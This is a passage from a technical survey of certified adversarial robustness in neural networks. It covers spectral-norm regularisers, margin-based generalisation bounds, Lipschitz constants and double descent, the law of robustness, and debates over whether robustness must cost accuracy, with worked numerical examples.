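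The printed proof also contains a mistake. One lemma bounds the effect of the combined noise by an expression that is zero whenever the weight noise is zero, even if the input is noisy. Adding the missing term, which is the product of the spectral norms times the length of the input noise, corrects the lemma. In this example the term is about 0.0002, compared with a permitted movement of 0.125, so the correction would hardly change the result.

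#### The regulariser and its gains

The theory gives a reason to train networks to have smaller spectral norms. For rows of given lengths, a matrix has the smallest spectral norm when its rows are at right angles. Computing the norm of every layer during training takes a lot of computation, so Jin and colleagues remove the ReLU units, which turns the network into a single matrix, and feed it Gaussian noise. The correlation between two outputs then equals the cosine of the angle between the corresponding rows. They add the sum of the absolute correlations, weighted by α, to the training loss. Computing this penalty once per pass through the data lengthened training by 0.5% to 3.3%.

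Encouraging right angles can improve the bound, even though orthogonal layers gave the largest norm ratio in the worked example. If the Frobenius norms stay fixed, halving the spectral norm of all ten layers multiplies the squared ratio by 4 but divides the squared product by about a million, so the bound improves if the margins don't shrink too much.

The penalty lowered the product of spectral norms in small networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. It also raised certified accuracy on both datasets, as well as on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Jin and colleagues plot the gains as curves and describe the increase in certified radius as modest. A large α reduced training accuracy, so they used values of 0.1 and 0.2.

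These experiments support the regulariser more than they support the theorem. Jin and colleagues chose σ by searching between 0.01 and 1 for the largest weight noise that reduced training accuracy by no more than about 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets, rather than calculating it from their formula. Even the smallest value in that range is over 2,000 times what the formula allows in the ten-layer example. The curves plot certified accuracy on test data, so they don't show whether the generalisation gap shrank.

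### What happens when researchers control the margin

A bound that is far too large may still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones. Nobody can predict random labels on new data, so a network that memorises them has a large generalisation gap. The raw margins were similar for both sets of labels, but the margins divided by spectral complexity were clearly smaller for the random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

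Normalised margins separated other tasks less clearly. On CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, they looked about as bad as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn something useful only from the true labels. This evidence is all correlational, because Bartlett and colleagues changed the task and observed both the margins and the generalisation gap.

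Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) controlled the margins directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They scaled every input to the same length, trained the network to reach a chosen margin on each example, and rescaled the weights after every step to keep their Frobenius norms fixed.

With this control they reversed the pattern that Bartlett and colleagues had found. They trained two identical networks on 1,000 MNIST images, one with true labels and a target margin of 1, the other with random labels and a target margin of 100. The network trained on random labels had larger spectrally normalised margins, but its test accuracy was only 10% (chance level), compared with 81% for the other network.

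This result is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on error, but it shows that the limit must be loose. With ten equally likely random labels, any classifier errs on 90% of new examples. If the network trained on random labels fitted all of them, the sampling term in its bound must be at least about 0.9, barring an unlucky sample. The network trained on true labels had smaller normalised margins, so its bound must be at least as high, although its actual error was 19%.

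In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained two networks to have nearly the same margins, normalised by Frobenius norms, on the same 500 correctly labelled images. One network also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images. Its test accuracy was 35%, compared with 81% for the other. Farhang and colleagues also compared networks without adding randomly labelled images. For training sets of five images, they drew random weights until a network classified all five correctly, then trained a second network by gradient descent to give the same outputs on them. At some widths, average test accuracy differed between the two methods even though the normalised margins were almost identical.

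The result was different when nothing in the training worked against generalisation. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images in three experiments, varying the scale of the initial weights, the target margin or the normalised margin itself. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin, and the results of all three fell on nearly the same curve. Because they set the margin themselves, this is much better evidence of causation than a correlation across tasks would be, at least for small networks on a simple dataset.

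They explain both outcomes by treating a trained network as a random draw from all the functions that fit the training data. The average of these functions predicts well, and each draw adds noise to it. A larger normalised margin makes the average larger relative to the noise. If this is right, averaging many networks with small margins should help as much as raising the margin of one network, and it did in their experiments. The explanation also allows for functions that fit the training data with large margins but predict badly on other data. Ordinary training rarely produces them, but researchers can search for them deliberately.

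### Lipschitz constants and double descent

Other studies observe how the Lipschitz constant changes with network size when it is left uncontrolled. As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the network is just wide enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and the width at the peak is the interpolation threshold.

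Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 without explicitly limiting their slope. The true Lipschitz constant of a large network takes too long to compute, so they bounded it above by the product of the layers' constants and below by the steepest slope at any training image. Both bounds rose up to the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as the test loss did.

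Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same shape in convolutional networks and ResNets trained with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. They tracked both the product of spectral norms and the root-mean-square slope over the training images, which cannot exceed the steepest slope and is usually well below it. They also proved that a network's average sensitivity to its weights limits its average sensitivity to its inputs, up to a factor that depends on the first layer and the smallest input norm. This partly explains why training that settles where the loss is insensitive to the weights might also produce smoother functions.

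The two estimates of the Lipschitz constant follow the same trend but differ greatly in size. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found them about 40 orders of magnitude apart. They argue that the lower estimate is close to the steepest slope in the region where real data lie. In a two-dimensional example where they could check the slope at a million points, the lower estimate was 136, the steepest slope they found was 144, and the upper estimate was 389. On ImageNet, blending the images with the steepest slopes raised the slopes by less than a factor of two.

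The generalisation bounds of Bartlett and Neyshabur use the product of spectral norms. If the slope near the data is what matters for generalisation, this product can be 10⁴⁰ times too large. Khromov and Singh suggest reworking the bounds around that slope, but it would not by itself yield a certificate, because only an upper estimate is safe for certification.

Both studies varied the width, which may affect smoothness and test error separately, so the matching curves do not establish that smoothness reduces error. Khromov and Singh intervened on smoothness more directly by penalising large Lipschitz constants during training, and the peak became less pronounced in both the Lipschitz estimates and the test loss. But this penalty may also make the network fit the training data less closely, which could by itself lower a peak caused by fitting noisy data.

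A small Lipschitz constant can also mean that a network has failed to learn. A network that gives every input the same scores, for example, has learned nothing but has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Khromov and Singh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of shuffled labels. The Lipschitz estimate first rose as the networks fitted more wrong labels, then fell once there were too many to memorise. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, which agrees with theoretical lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a network of a given size that fits noisy data.

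## How large must a network be to fit its data smoothly?

Solving n equations usually takes only n unknowns, so a network with about as many parameters as training examples can often fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes far more parameters, roughly the number of examples multiplied by the number of input features. They call this the law of robustness.

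### The law and its conditions

Suppose a network has p parameters, takes d input features, returns a single score and trains on n examples with labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, which is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

L ≥ Ω̃( (ε/σ) × √(nd/p) ),

where Ω̃ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant L near 1 while fitting a fixed share of the noise therefore takes a number of parameters of order nd.

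The noise matters because no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data. A training error below σ² means that the network has fitted some of the noise. Without noise, the true labelling rule might be smooth and need few parameters, so no such law could hold. For labels that are coin flips between −1 and 1, σ² is 1. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong, which for two classes gives a σ² of about 0.13.

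The law also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at nearly every input. For a constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ).

High-dimensional Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere have this property when the inputs have length about 1. The theorem also allows mixtures, such as one isoperimetric source for each class, which is important because a smooth score that hardly varies could not separate cats from dogs.

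The last condition is that the weights are not astronomically large. The reason for it comes from the proof.

### Why fitting noise takes many candidates

The argument is simplest for coin-flip labels and an exact fit:

1. Fix one function f before seeing the data. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the chance that f equals +1 at a random input is at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). With 3,072 inputs, c = 1 and L = 10, that is about 4 in 10 million.
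2. About half of the n labels are +1, and f has to match all of them. Leaving out constants, the chance of this is at most exp(−nd/L²).
3. With N candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²). A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least of order nd/L².
4. Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid turns the network's possible functions into a finite list, with log N of order p up to a logarithmic factor. So p must be at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

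Step 4 fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large, because a single weight could then index an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network of this kind with one adjustable weight. With high probability, it can match at least three quarters of the random labels with L of order d^(3/2), even when n grows exponentially with d. Its activation function is so complicated that they could not write it down explicitly.

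Two-layer ReLU networks do not have this loophole, as Shmalo (2026) shows in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. Each unit creates a crease in the function along a flat surface, and creases on different surfaces cannot cancel each other out. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a crease. One can therefore rewrite the function with bounded weights, however large the original weights are, and count candidates as before, losing one logarithmic factor.

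The law also applies to pruned networks. If only s of a network's p weights are non-zero, Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends on s times a logarithmic factor instead of p, because choosing which weights to keep adds relatively few candidate networks.

### From 50,000 images to 150 million parameters

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million. If we ignore constants and assume coin-flip labels, a network needs about 150 million parameters to fit the labels with L = 1. With 1 million parameters, L would be at least 12, and with 50,000 it would be at least 55. If the noise level is only 0.13, a perfect fit with L = 1 needs about 20 million parameters.

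The rate is essentially the best possible. One can place a smooth bump around each training input, narrow enough not to reach the others, with height equal to that input's label. Storing every centre and label takes n(d + 1) numbers, here 153.65 million, and L stays bounded. But this function does not generalise, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so nearly every new input falls outside all the bumps and gets a score of zero.

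The constants are much less favourable than the rate. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, L ≥ (ε/512) × √(nd/(cQ)), where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term for the confidence level. For the coin-flip example with c = 1, this forces L above 1 only if Q is below 586, so the network can have at most about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but the law is still better read as a description of how size and smoothness scale than as a way to choose the size of a particular network.

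It is also unclear which d to use. Because photographs fill so little of pixel space, Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension. They can prove this for certain positively curved surfaces, but nobody knows whether real images lie on one. The choice changes the answer enormously:

| Dataset | Dimension | n × d |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 784 (every pixel) | 47 million |
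| MNIST | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| ImageNet, 14 million images | about 200,000 (every input) | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion |
| ImageNet | 40 | 560 million |

Bubeck and Sellke compare the second row with adversarial-training experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured empirical robustness on test data in the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

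"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggests that robust networks for ImageNet may not exist yet because they would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This figure assumes that the data have an effective dimension in the high hundreds or thousands. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would put the requirement within the range of those existing networks. That estimate may be too low, since data on a smaller surface behave as if they had more dimensions. The calculation also uses all 14 million ImageNet images, about eleven times the usual training set.

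### The law as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also derive the law from a bound on the generalisation gap. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in a class can match random signs. For networks with p parameters and Lipschitz constant at most L, isoperimetry limits the gap in average loss to

Õ( L × √(p/(nd)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The law follows in one step. Error on new data is at least σ², so a training error of σ² − ε means a gap of at least ε. Then ε can be at most of order L√(p/(nd)), which gives the law without the factor 1/σ.

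Without isoperimetry, counting parameters gives a bound of order √(p/n). For 1 million parameters and 50,000 images, this is 4.5, compared with 0.08 from the new bound at L = 1. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √d/L, so its advantage disappears once L reaches about √d, which is 55 here. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold, √(d/c), for when isoperimetry is stronger than Hoeffding's inequality.

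Unlike the margin bounds of Bartlett and Neyshabur, this bound depends directly on the number of parameters. At L = 1 and 150 million parameters, it is about 1, so it becomes vacuous at the size where the law first permits a smooth fit to the noise.

### Other kinds of data

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and allow any input distribution within a ball of radius 1. They prove two lower bounds on L, of order ε√(n/p) and εn^(1/d).

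The bound ε√(n/p), which still requires bounded weights, rules out smooth fits to noise by networks with far fewer parameters than examples. The factor √d is missing because, for an arbitrary distribution, the chance that a smooth function is far from its average need not shrink as d grows. Wu and colleagues infer that p of order n may be enough, and point out that networks with about 1 million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a weaker lower bound does not show that a smaller network suffices. They also present the result as a proof of an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks. Shmalo states that conjecture with √(n/m), where m is the number of neurons. Each neuron has about d weights, so the bound Wu and colleagues prove is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

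The bound εn^(1/d) applies to every function, however many parameters it has. As more examples fill the same ball, the nearest ones get closer together, and noise can give them very different labels. A smooth fit is therefore impossible once n grows faster than exponentially with d. For CIFAR-10 with all 3,072 inputs, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound does not rule out a smooth fit. The same number of examples in ten dimensions would give about 3, before constants.

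Wu and colleagues call this a "curse of big data" and suggest that removing training data may sometimes improve robustness. However, the bound applies only to networks that fit noise, and stopping training when the error reaches the noise level avoids it. They also prove that, for some distributions, any learner with bounded L needs exponentially many examples in d to predict well, so removing data could do more harm than good.

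Peter keeps a concentration assumption but relaxes other conditions. Log-concave distributions, which include bell curves and exponential distributions, can have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. For suitably scaled log-concave data, the lower bound on L shrinks by a factor of order √(log d), about 2.8 for 3,072 inputs. The theorem requires Q to be at most 61n, or about 3 million for 50,000 images, so it does not cover networks with 150 million parameters. Peter proves that the theorem needs some limit of this kind, though perhaps not this exact one.

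Peter shows that the law holds at the same rate for a classifier with K class scores if one measures smoothness by the square root of the sum of the scores' squared Lipschitz constants. The bound for the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K (about 3.2 for ten classes), unless the noise is independent of the input.

The rate also holds when each input depends on the one before, as in a Markov chain, but only under strict conditions on sample size. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, only networks with about three parameters meet these conditions, and networks that small could not fit the noise.

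### The link to the robust generalisation gap

Bubeck and Sellke called the interplay between training error, worst-case smoothness and robust error on new data "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the three with a short inequality. Let an attacker move each input by at most ρ, and measure robust error by the largest squared error the attacker can cause:

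1. Moving an input by ρ changes the score by at most Lρ, so an error of size e grows to at most e + Lρ.
2. Squaring and averaging over the training data gives a robust training error of at most (√(training error) + Lρ)². This step uses the fact that the average size of the errors is at most the square root of their mean square.
3. On new data, the expected squared error is at least σ² even without an attack, and an attacker can only increase it.
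4. Subtracting gives

robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√(training error) + Lρ)².

If σ² = 0.25, the training error is 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, then the robust training error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The inequality guarantees a positive gap only when Lρ is below 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

A smoother network has a larger guaranteed gap because smoothness keeps the robust training error low, while noise limits how low the error on new data can go. Smoothness does not make the network worse. Without an attacker, the same inequality gives an ordinary gap of at least 0.21, so the guaranteed gap comes entirely from fitting noise.

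Applying the inequality's first two steps to new data gives an upper limit on robust error, which the inequality itself does not. If the ordinary error on new data is 0.30, the robust error there is at most (√0.30 + 0.1)² = 0.42. A network with a small Lρ that predicts well on new data therefore also predicts well under attack. It is still an open question when training finds such a network and how that depends on the network's size.

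More and colleagues do not answer this question, and they note that their bounds do not depend directly on the number of parameters. They combine the gap inequality with Rademacher complexity to obtain lower bounds on L. Over all Lipschitz functions, they report a bound of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues do. For functions with small robust loss, their bound also depends on ρ and the size of that loss. They attribute the difference to considering only functions that training might reach. But the dependence on ρ comes from the gap inequality, which they use in both arguments, so the restriction may not cause it. For a fixed ρ, the second bound also levels off as n grows, at 0.3/ρ in the example. They report no experiments, and their results cover only squared loss.

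### What extra parameters do not guarantee

Training may not find a smooth fit even when a network has enough parameters for one. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size, but certain models based on the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to network training, become robust once p is of order nd. Enlarging a certified network may therefore achieve little unless the architecture and training make use of the extra parameters.

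The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, while a certificate requires the function to be well behaved only near a particular input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noise with an exponentially small average squared slope. Suppose two inputs at distance 1 have scores of 1 and −1, and the sign of the score decides the class. If the score falls evenly between them, L is 2 and the Lipschitz certificate has radius 1/2 at each input. If the score stays flat within 0.4 of each input and falls steeply in the middle, L is 10 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.1. The decision boundary is still 0.5 from each input, and complete verification could certify a radius of almost 0.5.

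The result of von Berg and colleagues is harder to avoid in this way because it limits the average distance to the decision boundary itself. No certified radius can exceed the distance to the boundary, so the result limits every certification method. As Peter summarises it, if a classifier fits n samples with d inputs each and comes from a finite class of eᵖ candidates, with p at least n, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 inputs each, again leaving out constants, this limit is about 0.02 at p = 50,000 and reaches 1 at p of about 2.8 million, far below the 150 million parameters that the Lipschitz version requires.

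## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Besides size, a possible obstacle to robustness is that an attacker may find it easy to alter some of the information that makes a classifier accurate. A robust classifier would then have to ignore that information and would make more mistakes. This loss of accuracy is unavoidable for some data distributions, but for others a classifier exists that is both robust and perfectly accurate. Researchers disagree about which kind of distribution photographs resemble.

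### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which a robust classifier must be less accurate. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the d other features is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and has mean η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

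With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03, so the sign of the average matches the class 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the true class, moving their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the averaging classifier then falls to 0.13%. The reliable feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

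No cleverer combination of features avoids the choice. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the first feature and the attacker's radius is at least 2η. Their argument is easy to follow with 10,000 examples and p = 0.95:

1. In 500 of the examples, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features together point to the right class.
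2. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 mistakes, so it can follow the reliable feature on at most 100 of these 500 examples, or 20%.
3. In the other 9,500 examples, the attacker reverses the weak features. These examples now look just like clean ones from the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong.
4. The classifier cannot tell the difference, so it follows the reliable feature on at most 20% of the 9,500. That gives 1,900 correct answers, or 19%. (In the 500 examples from step 1, the attack leaves every feature pointing to the wrong class. Getting any of those right would cost further mistakes on clean data.)

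At 96% clean accuracy the limit on robust accuracy is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%.

The robust classifier therefore has to stop using the weak features, which together carry the most information about the class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 here), ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training against the attacker gives 95% for both. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

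They found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas robust training ignored them. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

People recognise photographs well and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so they might seem to be a counterexample. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

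### Accuracy and robustness for separated classes

The classes in this task overlap, because a Gaussian has no outer limit. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that the loss of accuracy disappears if the classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution r-separated if possible examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Every such distribution has a classifier that is right everywhere within distance r of every example, and whose scores are locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r within that distance of each example.

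The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score.

1. An example's own class has a score of 0, and every other class has a score of at least 2.
2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1.
3. The score of the right class therefore stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction does not change.

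Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. The table below gives these distances in the maximum norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The theorem covers attacks up to half the separation, so the attack radius must be smaller than the figure in the last column.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
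|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues first set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Test images were at least as far from training images of other classes as training images of different classes were from each other. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is not intrinsic.

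The theorem requires a gap between all possible images of different classes, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

That argument would also imply that robustness need not reduce accuracy on the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the loss is provably unavoidable. In a sample of 50,000 examples from this task, each with 10,000 weak features, the chance that even one pair from opposite classes differs by 4 or less in every feature is below one in a billion. The sample is therefore separated by more than 60 times the attack radius of 0.06. A classifier could memorise this sample robustly and still fail on new examples. With thousands of features, a large separation in the maximum norm is weak evidence that the classes themselves are separate.

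A small separation would not prove much either. If two images of different classes are almost identical, a classifier has to fail on one of them, but a few such pairs among 50,000 images would hardly affect its accuracy.

### Can a 1-Lipschitz network draw the right boundary?

Certified networks often have a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not make them too simple to separate the classes. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing any prediction, so the constraint limits how steeply the scores can change but not how complicated the decision boundary can be. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

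For two classes, it helps to think of the score as the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius at each input equals the true distance to the boundary. If the boundary is the most accurate one possible, no other classifier with the same accuracy has better certificates. If there is a gap between the classes, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors.

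They attribute much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss function. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−τs)), where s is the score, counted as positive if the prediction is right, and τ is the temperature setting. The choice of τ matters for a 1-Lipschitz network because the constraint limits how large the scores can be. Without that limit, the scores can grow as large as needed, so τ hardly matters.

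Suppose one image is misclassified with s = −0.1 and another is classified correctly with s = 0.5. At τ = 1, the usual default, correcting the first image by raising s to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.100. Raising s for the second image to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.103, so enlarging its margin helps slightly more than fixing the mistake. At τ = 100, fixing the mistake lowers the loss by 10, while enlarging the other margin has practically no effect.

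Raising the temperature τ therefore favours accuracy over large certified radii. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, counting mistakes as negative margins. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. By tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. Clean and robust accuracy still traded off as they varied the settings, even though 1-Lipschitz networks can represent a good boundary.

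### A ceiling from Bayes error

Separation is also doubtful if some images have no single correct label. A small, blurry photograph may show either a cat or the back of a dog. If 70% of the photographs that look exactly like it show cats, the best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all inputs. Zhang and Sun (2024) answer Yang and colleagues in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* by citing a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images.

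Requiring robustness can increase the overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun replace each input with a random point in the ball around it and keep the label, which widens every class. They prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. On two artificial datasets, with a maximum-norm radius of 0.15, the error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the Bayes error of the widened classes, because a prediction that is right everywhere in a ball is also right at a random point in it.

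Nobody knows the true distribution of each class of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimate it using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds up the bumps. They then count all inputs near the boundary between the widened classes as failures, along with the overlap that remains elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. The best result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017.

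The ceiling depends heavily on the estimated distribution. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so widening each one by 0.008 leaves a gap of at least 0.196 and creates no overlap. The overlap comes instead from the bumps, which are an assumption about images that nobody has collected.

The formula can also give a ceiling that is too low, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose cats are spread evenly between 0 and 1, dogs between 1.2 and 2.2, and the radius is 0.1. A boundary at 1.1 gives 100% certified accuracy. Zhang and Sun's formula counts every example between 1.0 and 1.2 as a failure. No real examples fall in that range, but the formula uses the widened distribution, which puts 2.5% of its examples there. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 97.5%, although this classifier reaches 100%. For their first artificial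 dataset, the formula gives 85.72%, while the valid limit is 90.76%.

The figure of 67.49% is therefore an estimate. A classifier could exceed it without contradicting any theorem, and one may already have done so. The figure of 62.84% does not show how close current methods come, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports improving on the best earlier certified training at the same norm and radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests another new method at that norm and radius. Certificates from randomised smoothing also count if their Euclidean radius is at least 0.435, the distance from an image to the farthest corner of the 2/255 box.

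A weaker definition of robustness raises the limit on accuracy. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, count a prediction as robust if at most a share κ of the points in the ball change it. The limit rises with κ, and they cite a loss of only about 5% for κ = 0.1. But an attacker can search for the few points that do change the prediction, which this definition allows.

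### Constant labels or constant probabilities?

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers define robust error. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the standard loss in adversarial training compares the network's probabilities at the altered input with the true probabilities at the original input. This rewards a network for keeping all its probabilities constant throughout the ball, whereas a certificate requires only that the top class stay the same.

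Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one image and 0.7 at a nearby one. A network that reports both correctly predicts "cat" both times, but it incurs a loss of about 0.12 when its output at the second image is compared with the true probabilities at the first. It could lower that loss by reporting a probability closer to 0.9 at the second image, which would be less accurate. Pang and colleagues instead compare the network's probabilities with the true ones at the altered input, so a network that reports the true probabilities everywhere has no loss. They call this measure the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE.

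Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so researchers cannot minimise SCORE directly. But if one measures the difference between probabilities with a proper distance, and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball, then

|standard robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ standard robust error + C.

If C = 0.12, a network with a standard robust error of 0.05 has a SCORE of at least 0.07. Reducing the standard robust error to zero raises SCORE to 0.12. In a one-dimensional experiment with about this value of C, SCORE began to rise once training had reduced the standard robust error to C.

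Because of this inequality, Pang and colleagues trained with squared error instead of the usual measure. On CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, this raised the clean accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 49.14% to 49.57%. The gains are modest, and the robustness was measured empirically, without certificates.

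The new definition cannot remove the loss of accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' task, because Pang and colleagues assume that the true top class stays the same throughout each ball, and in that task it often changes. They also accept that a trade-off can remain when data are limited.

### Can finite data reveal the good classifier?

Even if the classes are separate, training has to find the boundary from examples. The classifier that Yang and colleagues construct uses the distance to every possible member of each class. If it can measure distances only to training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. It will then mislabel an unseen cat that is closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat there, even if every dog is at least 0.2 away.

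Béthune and colleagues prove a learning guarantee for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain when the score is below a chosen margin. The guarantee holds for networks of any size, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input features. If the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 and the margin is 0.5, the VC dimension is at least 2ⁿ for n features. For CIFAR-10, 2ⁿ is also the number of cells in Xu and Mannor's bound when each feature's range is split in half, so this guarantee is of no use there either.

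In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network withstood attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. Its clean test accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. The gap between training and test robustness could mean that the training method was poor or the data too few, as Yang and colleagues suspect. But a network that had memorised a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would show the same gap, so the gap alone cannot settle the dispute.

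Changing the training method while keeping the data fixed is more informative. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES, randomly switching off units during training, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. At least some of the loss in accuracy was therefore avoidable, although clean accuracy was still about nine points below the ordinary network's.

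## Why does training for certificates cost accuracy, and what wins it back?

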